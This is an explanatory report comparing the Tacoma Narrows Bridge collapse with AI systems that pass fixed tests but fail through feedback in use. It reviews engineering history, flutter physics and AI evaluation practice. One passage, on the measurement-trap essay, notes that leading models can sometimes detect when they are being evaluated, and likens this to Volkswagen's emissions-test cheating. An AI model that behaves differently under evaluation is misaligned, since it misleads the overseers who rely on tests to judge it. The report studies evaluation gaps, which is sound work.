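# The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse as a Precedent for AI Systems That Fail Through Feedback

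## Fixed tests, feedback loops and the question the bridge raises

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on July 1, 1940, and fell on November 7 that year in a steady wind of about 42 miles per hour. The design met the static load criteria of its day, but the deck began to twist, and this motion drew energy from the wind until the deck broke. Tests of AI systems may miss similar failures. Developers score the systems on fixed inputs, then deploy them among users, tools and other AI systems that react to what they do. The question is whether a system can pass such tests and then fail because of those reactions.

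### A microphone beside its loudspeaker

The engineering terms are easiest to explain with a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. The loudspeaker's weight on its stand is a static load, a force that stays constant or changes so slowly that whatever supports it settles. A bridge's own weight and a row of parked cars are also static loads. A knock to the stand is a dynamic load, one that changes fast enough to set things moving. The stand wobbles briefly, then comes to rest because of damping, the loss of energy from the motion through friction and air resistance.

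Resonance is a large response to an outside force that repeats at an object's natural frequency, the rate at which it would swing or ring if left alone. A singer who holds the right note can make a loose panel on a loudspeaker buzz, and the buzz stops when the singer stops.

The howl of a sound system works differently and can start without anyone singing. The microphone picks up a little noise, the amplifier enlarges it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write this as a recursion in *Advancing Acoustic Howling Suppression through Recursive Training of Neural Networks*. In their recursion, the microphone signal at any moment is the talker's voice plus an amplified copy of the microphone signal from a fraction of a second earlier, altered by the room. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small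 deviation. At a gain of 0.9, fifty trips shrink a noise to about half a percent of its original size, while at 1.1 they make it more than a hundred times larger, and it keeps growing until the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

Physicists call this a self-excited oscillation, or self-oscillation. *Self-oscillation* (Jenkins, 2011) defines it as a regular motion kept up by a power source that has no matching rhythm of its own, so the motion itself sets the timing of the power. In the hall the power comes from a wall socket, and at Tacoma it came from a steady wind. In the equations, damping turns negative, so each cycle adds energy instead of removing it. The swing then grows by equal proportions, like compound interest, whereas a resonating object's swing grows only by equal steps without damping and levels off with any damping.

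MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a teaching note for a course on differential equations, calls the long-taught explanation that resonance destroyed the bridge "worthless", since the wind was not gusting at anything like the bridge's natural frequency. The cause of the motion determines what a test could have caught. If rhythmic gusts had done the damage, engineers could in principle have caught the problem by recording the gusts and applying them to a model of the deck. No set of recorded inputs is enough to test for a self-excited motion, because the dangerous part of the force does not exist until the deck moves.

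People can drive a bridge's motion, as the wind did at Tacoma. When the London Millennium Footbridge opened in 2000, it swayed sideways under its pedestrians. By Jenkins's account, their attempts to walk straight on the swaying deck pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. An AI system with users is closer to this case than to Tacoma.

### A neural network inside the howl

A hearing aid's microphone and loudspeaker are very close together, and it howls for the same reason a hall's sound system does. *In-the-Loop Training of Deep Feedback Cancellation for Hearing Aids* (Voit and Doclo, 2026) describes neural networks that prevent this. The network estimates how sound leaks from the loudspeaker back to the microphone, and the device subtracts the estimate. The risk of howling depends on the loop gain that remains after the subtraction, which engineers measure in decibels. A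 gain of 0 dB is a factor of exactly 1, so a negative number is safe and a positive one means the device may howl.

Voit and Doclo compared a version trained open-loop, on signals from hearing aids that were stable without any help, with one trained inside the loop, so that its own errors came back to it as input. Late in the second version's training, they turned the gain up far enough to make the simulated device unstable. They tested both versions on 616 measured leakage paths, with an abrupt change of path halfway through each 15-second clip.

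At low amplification the open-loop network did better, with a loop gain of −12.2 dB (roughly 0.25) against −9.9 dB (roughly 0.32) for the network trained inside the loop. At the highest amplification, the open-loop network's gain rose to +4.1 dB (about 1.6), while the other's stayed at −0.7 dB (about 0.92). That average is only slightly below 1, the threshold for instability, so some clips may well have exceeded it. Anyone who compared the networks only at low volume would have picked the one that becomes unstable when the wearer turns it up.

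Zhang and colleagues had found much the same for loudspeakers in rooms. Earlier networks had trained on microphone signals that researchers generated in advance, with either no suppression of the howl or perfect suppression. In use, suppression is partial, and the network receives remnants of its own earlier output. Between the lowest and highest amplification in their comparison, the best earlier network's signal-to-distortion ratio fell from about 3.0 dB to −3.5 dB, while that of a similar network trained in the feedback loop fell only from 3.9 dB to 2.1 dB. Training in the loop was awkward because the signal sometimes grew until the numbers overflowed, and the team had to cut a clip short as soon as howling set in.

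### How developers test AI systems in 2026

Benchmarks are the most widespread tool for evaluating AI, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a typical benchmark, a developer gives a model a fixed list of questions, and a program or another model grades the answers. This is a fixed test because someone sets the inputs in advance and they do not depend on what the system does. Question 40 is the same whatever the model answered to question 39. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs change the inputs it receives next.

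Agent tasks are partly of that kind. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and developers commonly test it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. A coding agent might be asked to build a small server. It writes files, runs them, reads the error messages and tries again, and then automatic checks show whether the server works. Because the agent keeps changing its own surroundings, its mistakes "can propagate and compound", according to a January 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. But the feedback loop can include only what is in the sandbox, such as files and error messages. The sandbox usually doesn't include a colleague who has come to trust the agent's summaries, or another company's agent that answers its emails.

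Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, closes the loop only when the tester reads each reply and adapts the next message to it. A prepared list of hostile prompts is another fixed test. Even an adaptive tester is looking for an input that breaks the system, and so is a poor stand-in for an ordinary user who drifts off course together with the model over several weeks.

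Trials with users come closest to real conditions. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines three levels: model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress the application, and field testing to study how people engage with AI in regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, and that the scenarios included planning meals and avoiding spoilers for television shows. NIST (2025) described the pilot as the first of its kind. A field trial can still miss a feedback loop if it ends before the loop builds up.

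### Two complaints about present evaluation

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered interaction between people and AI as of December 2023. That figure is three years old, and today's share is probably higher, because Anthropic says tests with several turns of conversation have become more common as models have improved.

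Their main complaint is that people use static benchmarks to make decisions that the benchmarks cannot support. Developers use them to decide whether to release a model and then to advertise it. Benchmarks also appear in procurement guidelines and policy debates, although a score on fixed questions gives little assurance about a particular group of users in a particular setting. They think red-teaming and one-off audits are also insufficient, because these don't add up to a systematic assessment. They want metrics that track performance in use, which researchers would keep correcting against what they observe after release, and institutions with the money to do this. They cite other fields as models, listing bridges first. The Tacoma collapse makes bridges a slightly awkward example, though they add that the stricter regimes elsewhere grew out of each field's own crises.

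Only part of this argument is about feedback. Much of it is that conditions in use differ from conditions in the test, for whatever reason. The part that bears directly on feedback loops is a warning that risks may develop in unexpected ways over time in long-running relationships between people and AI systems. Weidinger and colleagues call for more long-term studies of these relationships than researchers have published so far.

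In *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco describe a different feedback loop. Once a measure becomes a target, people work to the measure, and it becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to track. They argue that AI makes this worse because benchmark results feed straight back into what a model optimises, without anyone having to work out how to game the test. That is a strong claim, and their best-documented evidence is more modest. OpenAI disclosed that material from several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data. They also note that leading models can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated.

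This loop runs between the test and the developer, so it can ruin a fixed test even if the deployed system never influences its surroundings. A developer could eliminate the loop by writing new secret questions each month, but the test would still hold the environment fixed.

The essay includes two engineering cases in which tests misled for different reasons than they did at Tacoma. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. The contractor for the Hubble Space Telescope checked its mirror with misadjusted instruments. The static criteria at Tacoma could mislead without cheating or faulty instruments, because a deck can carry every load on the list and still be unstable in wind. Gasser and colleagues propose that oversight bodies keep several measures side by side, regularly recheck whether each one still tracks what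 it should, and give every major evaluation an expiry date. These are sensible precautions against gaming and miscalibration, but they would help with an instability only if one of the measures let the system act on its surroundings.

### Four conditions

It would be easy to call every AI failure after release another Tacoma. For the comparison to carry weight, a failure has to meet four conditions:

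1. The system passed tests that held its environment fixed.
2. In use, its output changed its later input.
3. Deviations grew as they went round the loop.
4. Cutting the loop would have prevented the failure.

It matters that a system passed its tests, because the failure of a system that was never tested, or that did badly in testing and was released anyway, is no evidence about what tests miss.

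Most feedback loops are harmless because disturbances in them don't keep growing. When a user spots a mistake and corrects it, the loop has a gain below 1. The bridge had bounced up and down for months, and according to MIT OpenCourseWare, engineers had already worked out that this vertical motion was self-limiting. Growth can also occur without oscillation. Airflow can twist an aircraft wing in a way that increases the force on it, which twists it further in the same direction. A model and a user who keep strengthening each other's opinion would resemble that wing more than a microphone howling with feedback.

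The condition about cutting the loop is the hardest to check. The check is easy in a hall, where switching off the microphone stops the howl. With a deployed AI system, investigators need to know what it would have done with inputs that its own outputs had not affected. Replaying the log of the failed session won't show this, because the log already contains the effects of the loop and the system may fail on it again. A better comparison is to run the same request in a fresh conversation, or the same job in a clean copy of the workspace.

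### Feedback failure and distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs on which developers tested a system and the inputs it receives in use. In an ordinary shift, the system does not cause the difference. A speech recogniser tested on clean recordings may do badly on a noisy street, but the traffic would be just as loud with the device switched off. With feedback, the system's own output shifts the inputs. The rhythmic gusts in the old resonance account of the bridge's collapse would have been an ordinary shift, whereas the forces produced by the deck's own twisting came from feedback.

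The distinction matters because the two problems need different repairs. Developers can address an ordinary shift by collecting inputs from real use, adding them to the test and scoring the next system on them. Weidinger and colleagues recommend a similar approach and point to WildBench, a benchmark built from people's real interactions with AI. This helps less with feedback, because logged conversations record how users reacted to the system they were using at the time. A new model would have answered differently and received different replies. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in their work on sound, where no microphone signal prepared in advance could replace the real one, which depended on their own network's output.

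Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, also treat the two separately, listing the detection of drift under one heading of monitoring problems and "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" under another. But they use "feedback loop" more loosely than this report does, and some of the remarks they collected under it are about using customers' comments to improve a model.

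Many real cases will combine ordinary distribution shift with feedback, as the hearing aid does. When the wearer turns up the volume, the open-loop network meets gains that were absent from its training, which is an ordinary shift. The howl that may follow grows as sound goes round the feedback loop, and it stops if the loop is broken. No fixed test gave false reassurance in this case, because Voit and Doclo measured both networks with the loop closed, which is how they found the problem.

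## What was checked, what was seen and how the bridge fell

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge passed its required test, a fixed set of calculations about steady loads. The calculations were based on a theory that bridge designers had used successfully for thirty years.

### Why the deck could be so thin

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from two main cables by vertical ropes called suspenders. A light deck dips under each passing load, so nineteenth-century builders stiffened theirs with trusses, deep open frameworks of steel along each side. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan developed deflection theory, which showed that a long bridge could do without much of that steel. According to *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022), in the American structural engineering magazine STRUCTURE, Melan's main insight was that the deck and cables carry vertical loads together. A truck can't bend the deck without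 also pulling the cables out of their curve, and cables already tight under a great weight resist this. The centre span at Tacoma weighed 5,700 pounds per foot, according to figures in the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT)'s *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, so a 3,000-pound car added about as much weight as six more inches of bridge.

Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer, translated Melan's work and applied its theory to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. Over the next three decades, designers used the theory to make suspension bridges longer, lighter and cheaper. Engineers still use it today.

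Moisseiff and Frederick Lienhard, an engineer at the Port of New York Authority, extended the theory to wind from the side in *Suspension Bridges Under the Action of Lateral Forces* (1933). They calculated that the main cables, acting through the suspenders, would absorb up to half of the static wind pressure on the deck, according to a summary by PDHonline, a provider of courses for engineers. When wind pushes the deck sideways, it hangs at a slant, like a pendulum held off-centre, and its weight pulls it back. If the cables absorbed half of the pressure, the deck needed less steel to resist the wind.

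This calculation covered a constant wind force and the constant sideways bow it would cause in the deck. It left out lift, twisting, and any effect of the deck's movement on the force of the wind.

### From 25 feet of truss to 8 feet of girder

Clark Eldridge, the state's engineer for the project, had drawn up a conventional design by the spring of 1938, with trusses 25 feet deep and an estimated cost of $11 million. Moisseiff told the Public Works Administration (PWA), the federal agency that was to pay 45% of the cost, that he could cut the price to $7 million. According to WSDOT, the PWA then made the state hire him. The agency's head later denied having favoured any engineer, but Eldridge, who blamed the funders, was probably closer to the truth, according to STRUCTURE. The finished bridge cost $6.4 million.

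Moisseiff lengthened the centre span from 2,600 to 2,800 feet and replaced the trusses with plate girders, solid steel walls 8 feet deep. He argued from deflection theory that flatter cables and shorter side spans would supply the stiffness the trusses had provided. He also thought plate girders looked better and were easier to maintain. Wind can blow through an open truss, but a solid girder forces it over and under the deck.

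| Bridge | Centre span | Depth to span | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldridge's design (1938) | 2,600 ft | 1 to 104 | 1 to 67 |
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 1 to 168 | 1 to 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 1 to 209 | 1 to 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows as built (1940) | 2,800 ft | 1 to 350 | 1 to 72 |

The ratios for the three finished bridges are WSDOT's, and those for Eldridge's design are calculated from his dimensions. Eldridge's bridge would have been almost as narrow for its length as the one that collapsed, because the traffic forecasts justified only two lanes. Accounts of the collapse often stress the bridge's narrowness, but Moisseiff changed the depth more than the width. WSDOT reports that engineers who have studied Eldridge's plans believe his bridge would still be standing, though nobody can test that at full size.

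In August 1938 three engineers reviewed Moisseiff's design for the state. They wrote that they had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They reasoned that the only limit on how narrow the deck could be was how far it could bow sideways in the wind without frightening drivers, and they thought the span could safely have been longer. Another reviewer, T. L. Condron, said he was not qualified to check a long suspension span. He judged the design "probably technically sound" but urged the state to consider a wider deck.

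The state's own engineers were blunter and called Moisseiff's plan "fundamentally unsound", according to WSDOT. They complained that he had made the bridge lighter and narrower than any before it to save money. They were right to worry, but there is no record that they or Condron predicted that wind would make the deck move up and down or twist.

### A wind that only pushed sideways

Moisseiff designed the bridge for a wind of 120 miles per hour, which WSDOT says would have bowed the deck 20 feet sideways. The bridge fell in a wind of 42 miles per hour. The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so a wind of 42 miles per hour pushes about an eighth as hard as one of 120, which left a very large margin by the designers' measure.

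The engineers also built a scale model, as was standard practice, and used it to assess the bridge under static conditions, including wind forces. *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* (Fuller, Lang and Lang, 2000), a guide for physics teachers, gives two reasons why the engineers went no further. No one had worked out a theory of how suspension bridges behave in moving air, and military work was taking up the wind tunnels. An ordinary tunnel would not have been ideal anyway, because testing a bridge requires a large volume of slow, carefully controlled air.

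### The deck starts to move

In the summer of 1939 the engineers at Tacoma heard rumours that small waves were running along the deck of the new Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, on which Moisseiff had been a consultant. In the first week of May 1940, workmen finishing the steel floor at Tacoma saw larger waves in the deck there. WSDOT reports that some of the workmen chewed lemons to ward off seasickness. When the engineers contacted Moisseiff, he admitted that two of his recent bridges moved in the same way, though much less.

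That month the engineers installed four hydraulic jacks at the towers as shock absorbers, but they made no noticeable difference. David Glenn, the PWA's field engineer, refused to sign off on the bridge because of what he called faults in the design, but according to STRUCTURE, the PWA and the state overruled him. The Washington Toll Bridge Authority, which ran the bridge, hired F. Bert Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the motion. With the help of students, he built a 54-foot model of the whole bridge and an 8-foot model of a piece of its deck.

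The bridge opened on July 1 with the problem unsolved. In its most common motion, the whole centre span rose and fell as one piece about eight times a minute, by up to 2 feet. The largest waves Fuller and colleagues describe were about 5 feet from crest to trough, enough to hide the car ahead. Stronger winds tended to produce faster waves but not bigger ones. The deck could move up and down by several feet in a breeze of 3 or 4 miles per hour and stay still in a wind of 35. These observations do not fit a theory in which wind pushes a deck sideways with a force that grows with wind speed.

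Officials kept reassuring the public. In September Eldridge told a local newspaper that there was "nothing dangerous" about the bounce. He said the centre span could rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so the design easily allowed for a bounce of 4 feet. But this static allowance did not account for the wind, which can add energy to a bounce from one swing to the next.

By October the engineers had tied the side spans to the ground with cables and run diagonal stays between the main cables and the deck at midspan. (Fuller and colleagues date the stays to before the bridge opened.) The tie-down cables steadied the side spans but not the centre span, and one of these cables broke in a high wind on November 1.

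During his tests, Farquharson saw the model twist under certain conditions. After the collapse he told reporters, as WSDOT quotes him, that if the real bridge ever moved like that, "it would be the end of the bridge", but a remark made afterward is weak evidence of how alarmed he had been before. He advised the Authority that the solid girders were probably the cause, and that it could cut holes in them to let the wind through or cover them with curved steel fairings to deflect it. He finished the tests on November 2, after federal defence research had delayed them.

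On November 6 Farquharson, Eldridge and an engineer from the PWA agreed on the fairings. Eldridge expected to have enough of them up within ten days to steady the bridge in a south wind, and to have both sides covered within 45 days. The next morning he began sketching them and getting prices for the steel.

### The morning of November 7

At 7:30 that morning the wind was blowing at 38 miles per hour. Two hours later engineers measured 42 near the east end of the bridge, although fishermen near the west end thought the wind was substantially stronger there. Eldridge drove across at about 8:30 and saw the familiar waves, smaller than on other days. They must have grown after that, because Fuller and colleagues describe the morning's motion as larger than usual. Drivers were still paying their tolls and crossing at 9:30, by which time the centre span was moving in eight or nine segments, each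 rising and falling by about 3 feet, 36 times a minute.

The deck began to twist at 10:03, according to WSDOT's chronology. One half of the centre span tilted left while the other tilted right, then both rolled back the other way. The road stayed fairly still at midspan and along its centre line. The frequency of the motion dropped at once to 14 cycles a minute, then soon to 12. One observer thought the change happened "without any intermediate stages". By 10:07 the roadway was tilting by as much as 45 degrees, though Fuller and colleagues put the figure nearer 35.

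Most people know this motion from film, and many have seen it at the wrong speed. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, compared the common video copies with Farquharson's stopwatch readings and found that the copies show the twisting about 50% too fast. Each full twist actually took five seconds.

The authorities closed the bridge only after the twisting had begun. Leonard Coatsworth, a newspaper editor who had just driven onto it, crawled back towards the shore and left his daughter's dog in the car. The wind dropped briefly and the span steadied. Farquharson stayed near the east tower filming, still believing the bridge would settle. At about 10:55 he walked out to the car to fetch the dog, but it bit him. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell into the water, and by 11:10 nearly all of the centre span had followed, with the dog the only casualty.

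At midspan, stays connected the deck to a steel band around each main cable. At about ten o'clock the band on the north cable slipped, which probably started the twisting. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the band then slid back and forth over about 42 inches, lengthening the cable on one side of midspan and shortening it on the other. This let the two halves of the deck tilt in opposite directions. They believe the stays had been holding the twisting back until then. If so, the stays had done little to stop the visible bounce but had suppressed a more dangerous motion that nobody had yet seen on the real bridge.

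A slipping clamp explains how the twisting could begin, but not why it then grew until the deck broke. Engineers and physicists have argued about the cause of that growth ever since.

### The federal board's conclusions

The Federal Works Agency asked three engineers, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, to investigate. They delivered their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, on March 28, 1941, less than five months after the collapse. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints their fifteen conclusions. They found that the bridge "was well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that designers of such bridges usually considered, including wind. They attributed its failure to excessive oscillations caused by wind. In their tenth conclusion, they wrote that the usual criteria for rigidity against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces".

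Ammann and colleagues blamed the bridge's extraordinary flexibility and its small capacity to absorb dynamic forces. A deck with 25-foot trusses would have been much stiffer under any kind of load. Such trusses had given older bridges some protection against wind, though builders installed them partly for other reasons, such as traffic. Deflection theory correctly showed that a long bridge did not need all that steel to carry its traffic, but when designers removed it, they also removed wind protection that their calculations had never included.

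The board thought turbulence in the wind had probably caused the vertical waves and saw no convincing evidence of aerodynamic instability in them. But twisting tended to grow once it had started in a strong wind. The board was "reasonably certain" that the slipping cable band was the first failure, and thought it had probably set off the twisting.

The board was less hopeful about the remedies than Eldridge had been. It called them a rational effort but doubted that any stays could have made up for such a flexible deck. It found inconclusive evidence on whether fairings would have reduced the bounce, and some evidence that they would have made the twisting worse. The fairings might therefore not have saved the bridge, though the popular story is that it fell days before its cure arrived. Cutting holes in the girders might have been better, since Fuller and colleagues report that later wind-tunnel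 tests showed this would have improved stability.

Othmar Ammann, one of the three, was not a neutral judge of the design. He had worked with Moisseiff for years and had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which also had plate girders and moved in the wind, so he had some reason to present Moisseiff's methods as normal for their time. But the finding about static strength doesn't depend on his word. The bridge had carried its own weight and heavier traffic than forecast for four months, and no one had designed it for the twisting that broke it.

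### Wind failures that engineers had forgotten

John Roebling deliberately made the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 stable in wind. Walter Averill therefore overstated the case when he wrote in the trade magazine *Pacific Builder and Engineer*, a month after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, that no bridge designer had ever taken aerodynamic forces into account.

In 1941, four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures in *Engineering News-Record*. He argued that the motion at Tacoma only seemed new because such troubles "had simply been forgotten", as WSDOT quotes him. Fuller and colleagues list ten suspension bridges in Europe and the United States that storms destroyed or badly damaged between 1818 and 1889, from a 260-foot span at Dryburgh in Scotland to a 1,260-foot one at Niagara.

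After the collapse at Niagara, no major suspension bridge fell for half a century. According to WSDOT, by the 1930s the best designers blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The bridge historian David Billington found almost no sign that they recognized wind could move a deck vertically.

The board described the mistake slightly differently, saying nobody realised that forces which had wrecked much shorter and lighter bridges would affect one as large as Tacoma. That suggests the engineers knew about the old failures but thought Tacoma's size would protect it. STRUCTURE also notes that the literature of the day documented several of the failures well. Both accounts may be true of different people. Knowing the literature better would have reminded designers that wind could destroy bridges, but to find out whether a 2,800-foot deck was heavy enough to be safe, they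 needed to test a model that was free to move.

### Why the bridge stayed open

The engineers checked the design only under static loads, treating wind as a steady push. This explains only part of the failure. In the six months between the first waves in the deck and the collapse, the engineers measured the motion, tried several remedies and paid for wind-tunnel tests. They knew that the bridge was doing something their calculations had not predicted, and they still let cars onto it.

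One reason is that the bounce seemed to do no harm. Ammann and colleagues found that it had sometimes put high stresses on the girders, but they saw no evidence that it had damaged the structure. Before November 7, the real bridge had moved only vertically. Moisseiff was also among the most respected bridge engineers in the world, and federal and state experts had approved his plans. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge moved too, and it was still standing.

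Past storms may have added to confidence in the bridge. WSDOT says it stayed steady that autumn in winds of over 50 miles per hour, but Fuller and colleagues call the wind of November 7 the strongest the bridge had faced. If WSDOT is right, the staff had already watched the bridge survive stronger winds than the one that destroyed it. Even if Fuller and colleagues are right, the staff had often seen it stay still in a fairly strong wind.

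Closing the bridge would also have been costly and embarrassing. In its first four months it carried 1,661 vehicles a day, roughly three times as many as the ferries it replaced, and toll revenue was well above forecast. But the Authority was looking for cheaper insurance, which is perhaps the clearest sign that it did not expect to lose the bridge.

David Steinman, another leading bridge designer, gave a harsher account in 1954. He wrote that after the bridge opened he had offered its engineers his findings about wind, and they replied that they knew all about them and did not need his help. His account needs some caution because he wrote it long after the event and had proposed his own bridge for the same site in 1929. Farquharson's behaviour is better evidence. He had seen the model twist and knew more about the motion than anyone else there, yet he walked onto the real deck while it was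 twisting.

The bridge's months in use complicate the comparison with AI. From July to November 1940 it was in effect a closed-loop test at full size, with a real deck free to move in real wind. For four months the deck only bounced vertically, and because the bounce limited itself, the engineers took it as a sign of safety. An AI developer who watches a system in use for a few months could be misled in the same way if the conditions that make a deviation grow have not yet occurred. At Tacoma, the dangerous motion appeared in advance only in Farquharson's model, which he could test in a range of winds without waiting for the weather.

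## Experiments and simulations on why the deck twisted

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the twisting that broke the deck. One is resonance with vortices in the wind. Another is flutter, in which the twisting created the air forces that made it grow. The third is a structural instability, in which the deck bounced so hard that energy passed from the bounce into a twist without the wind playing a part. Engineers could have tested for resonance by measuring the vortices behind a fixed model, and for structural instability by shaking a model hard in still air. To find flutter, they needed a model that moved in a wind.

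### Vortices at the wrong frequency

Wind can't follow the sharp edges of a blunt object such as the deck's solid girder, so it rolls up into swirls, or vortices, that break away alternately from the top and the bottom. The pressure inside a vortex is low, so they pull the deck slightly up, then slightly down, in a regular rhythm. Textbooks have long presented this rhythmic pull as the outside force that resonance needs. *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022) quotes the claim from a fluid mechanics textbook published as late as 2016.

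Green and Unruh point out in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* that in a 42 mph wind the deck shed vortices about once a second (1 Hz) but twisted only once every five seconds (0.2 Hz). A force that goes through five cycles during each twist works against the motion about as much as with it. The shedding frequency also rises in proportion to wind speed, so it would have matched the twisting frequency in a wind of only 8 to 10 mph. The bridge must have met such winds often, but it did not twist in them.

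Shedding does explain the vertical motion. On the last morning the deck was bouncing 36 times a minute, or 0.6 Hz, which is much closer to the shedding frequency. The match need not be exact, because once a deck starts to move, the vortices tend to form in time with its motion, an effect engineers call lock-in. According to STRUCTURE magazine, lock-in probably caused the bounce familiar to drivers, and it is self-limiting as the swing grows.

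The resonance explanation may have lasted partly because people close to the event gave it. WSDOT quotes Farquharson's conclusion that rhythmic forces had produced an "intense resonant oscillation". Arioli and Gazzola's *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* reports that Theodore von Kármán, one of the three engineers on the federal board, was convinced that vortex shedding had amplified the twisting.

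### A force that depends on the twisting

In a 1991 article in the *American Journal of Physics*, the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan objected to the textbook account and described the twisting as self-excited. According to Scanlan's summary of their argument in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002), the deck's H-shaped cross-section readily set off a vortex at its upwind edge, and the deck had little stiffness against twisting. Together these produced flutter in a strong wind.

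The idea fits in one equation. Let θ be the deck's angle from level, θ′ the speed at which it is twisting and θ″ the acceleration. With no wind,

θ″ + bθ′ + ω²θ = 0

The last term is the stiffness that pulls the deck back to level, and ω sets the frequency of the twist. The middle term is the structure's own damping, which opposes the motion in proportion to its speed. MIT OpenCourseWare adds an air force that is also proportional to the speed of twisting, a₁θ′. (Another air force depends on the angle, but at Tacoma it only shifted the frequency slightly.) With the air force moved to the left-hand side,

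θ″ + (b − a₁)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

The total damping is now b − a₁, and a₁ depends on the wind speed. In a light wind a₁ is negative, so the air damps the twisting. In a stronger wind a₁ becomes positive and cancels some of the structure's damping. Once a₁ exceeds b, the total damping is negative and the peaks of the swing grow in proportion to e^((a₁ − b)t/2), where t is time. The critical wind speed is the speed at which a₁ equals b.

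For the federal report of 1941, a Professor Dunn of Caltech measured this effect in a wind tunnel, using a section model, a short rigid copy of the deck. The report's measurements show the damping changing from positive to negative at a critical wind speed. Evidence for flutter was therefore in print within five months of the collapse, though Scanlan suspected that too few people had read the report.

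*Flutter analysis methods for bridges stabilized with eccentric wings* (Starossek and Starossek, 2021) provides more recent measurements, using Tacoma as an example to study whether wings beside a deck could prevent flutter. The air forces came from a simplified model of the deck in a water tunnel. They assumed that the structure's damping was 0.54% of the amount needed to stop a swing from overshooting. The table converts their figures to wind speeds at the real bridge. A positive number means the wind adds energy to the twist, and a number above 1 means it adds more than the structure loses.

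| Wind speed | Energy from the wind, as a multiple of the structure's own loss |
|---|---|
| 21 mph | −1.2 |
| 23 mph | −0.5 |
| 26 mph | 0.4 |
| 29 mph | 1.2 |
| 34 mph | 1.9 |
| 41 mph | 3.0 |

Starossek and Starossek put the critical wind speed at 12.8 metres per second, or about 29 mph. At the 42 mph of November 7, their figures imply that each twist was about 8% larger than the one before, which is a loop gain of 1.08. At that rate, a tilt of one degree would reach 45 degrees in about 50 cycles, or just under four minutes. The real deck also took about four minutes, according to WSDOT's chronology. The match is partly luck, because the air forces in the calculation come from a model swinging through 8 degrees, and observers on the bridge saw the twisting start suddenly.

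### How a drifting vortex adds energy

The equation doesn't explain why a₁ turns positive. Billah and Scanlan thought vortices were essential to flutter, but the engineer Allan Larsen objected that they had not connected the vortices to the negative damping. In *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Larsen (2000) proposed a mechanism based on large vortices that form at the upwind edge and drift across the deck. Unlike the vortices of ordinary shedding, these come from the deck's own motion, so they form at the frequency of the twist.

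When the deck is level and its upwind edge is rising, a vortex forms on top of the deck, in the shelter of the upwind girder. The vortex's low pressure pulls up on the part of the deck beneath it. The vortex then drifts downwind at about a quarter of the wind's speed, adding energy to the deck's motion while it is over a rising part and removing energy while it is over a sinking part.

On November 7 the wind was about twice the critical speed in Larsen's model, so a vortex would have crossed the deck in half a twisting cycle:

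1. During the first quarter of the cycle, the vortex is over the upwind half of the deck. That half is rising, so the pull adds energy.
2. During the second quarter, the upwind half sinks and the downwind half rises. By now the vortex has passed the centre line and is over the downwind half, so it adds energy again.
3. The deck is level once more, with its upwind edge moving down. A new vortex forms underneath, and the process repeats upside down.

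At exactly the critical wind speed, a vortex takes one full twisting cycle to cross the deck. It passes over rising and sinking parts in equal measure, so the deck's energy gains and losses cancel. In a slightly slower wind, the vortex is still over the downwind half when that half begins to sink again, so the deck loses energy overall.

A vortex moving at a quarter of the wind speed U crosses a deck of width B in a time of 4B/U. At the critical speed, this equals the time of one cycle, 1/f, so U/(fB) = 4. In his own simulations, Larsen also replaced the solid girders with perforated ones, which stopped the vortices from forming and raised the critical speed severalfold.

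Green and Unruh found some evidence for the drifting vortices in the film of the collapse. As the roadway broke up, it threw cement dust into the air. A few frames show the dust caught in a large vortex moving across the deck beyond the abandoned car. The vortex passed the centre line in less than one cycle, as negative damping requires. This is a single event, but it seems to be the only record of how air moved over the real deck that day.

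Green and Unruh also found a fault in Larsen's model, which assumes that a vortex drifts at a constant speed and pulls on the deck with a constant force. The model works near the critical wind speed, but in stronger winds the energy it predicts does not match the wind-tunnel measurements. In Green and Unruh's version, the vortex first grows behind the upwind girder for about a quarter of a cycle. Its pull is therefore strong while the deck is turning fastest in the same direction, and weakens later as the vortex drifts off the downwind edge.

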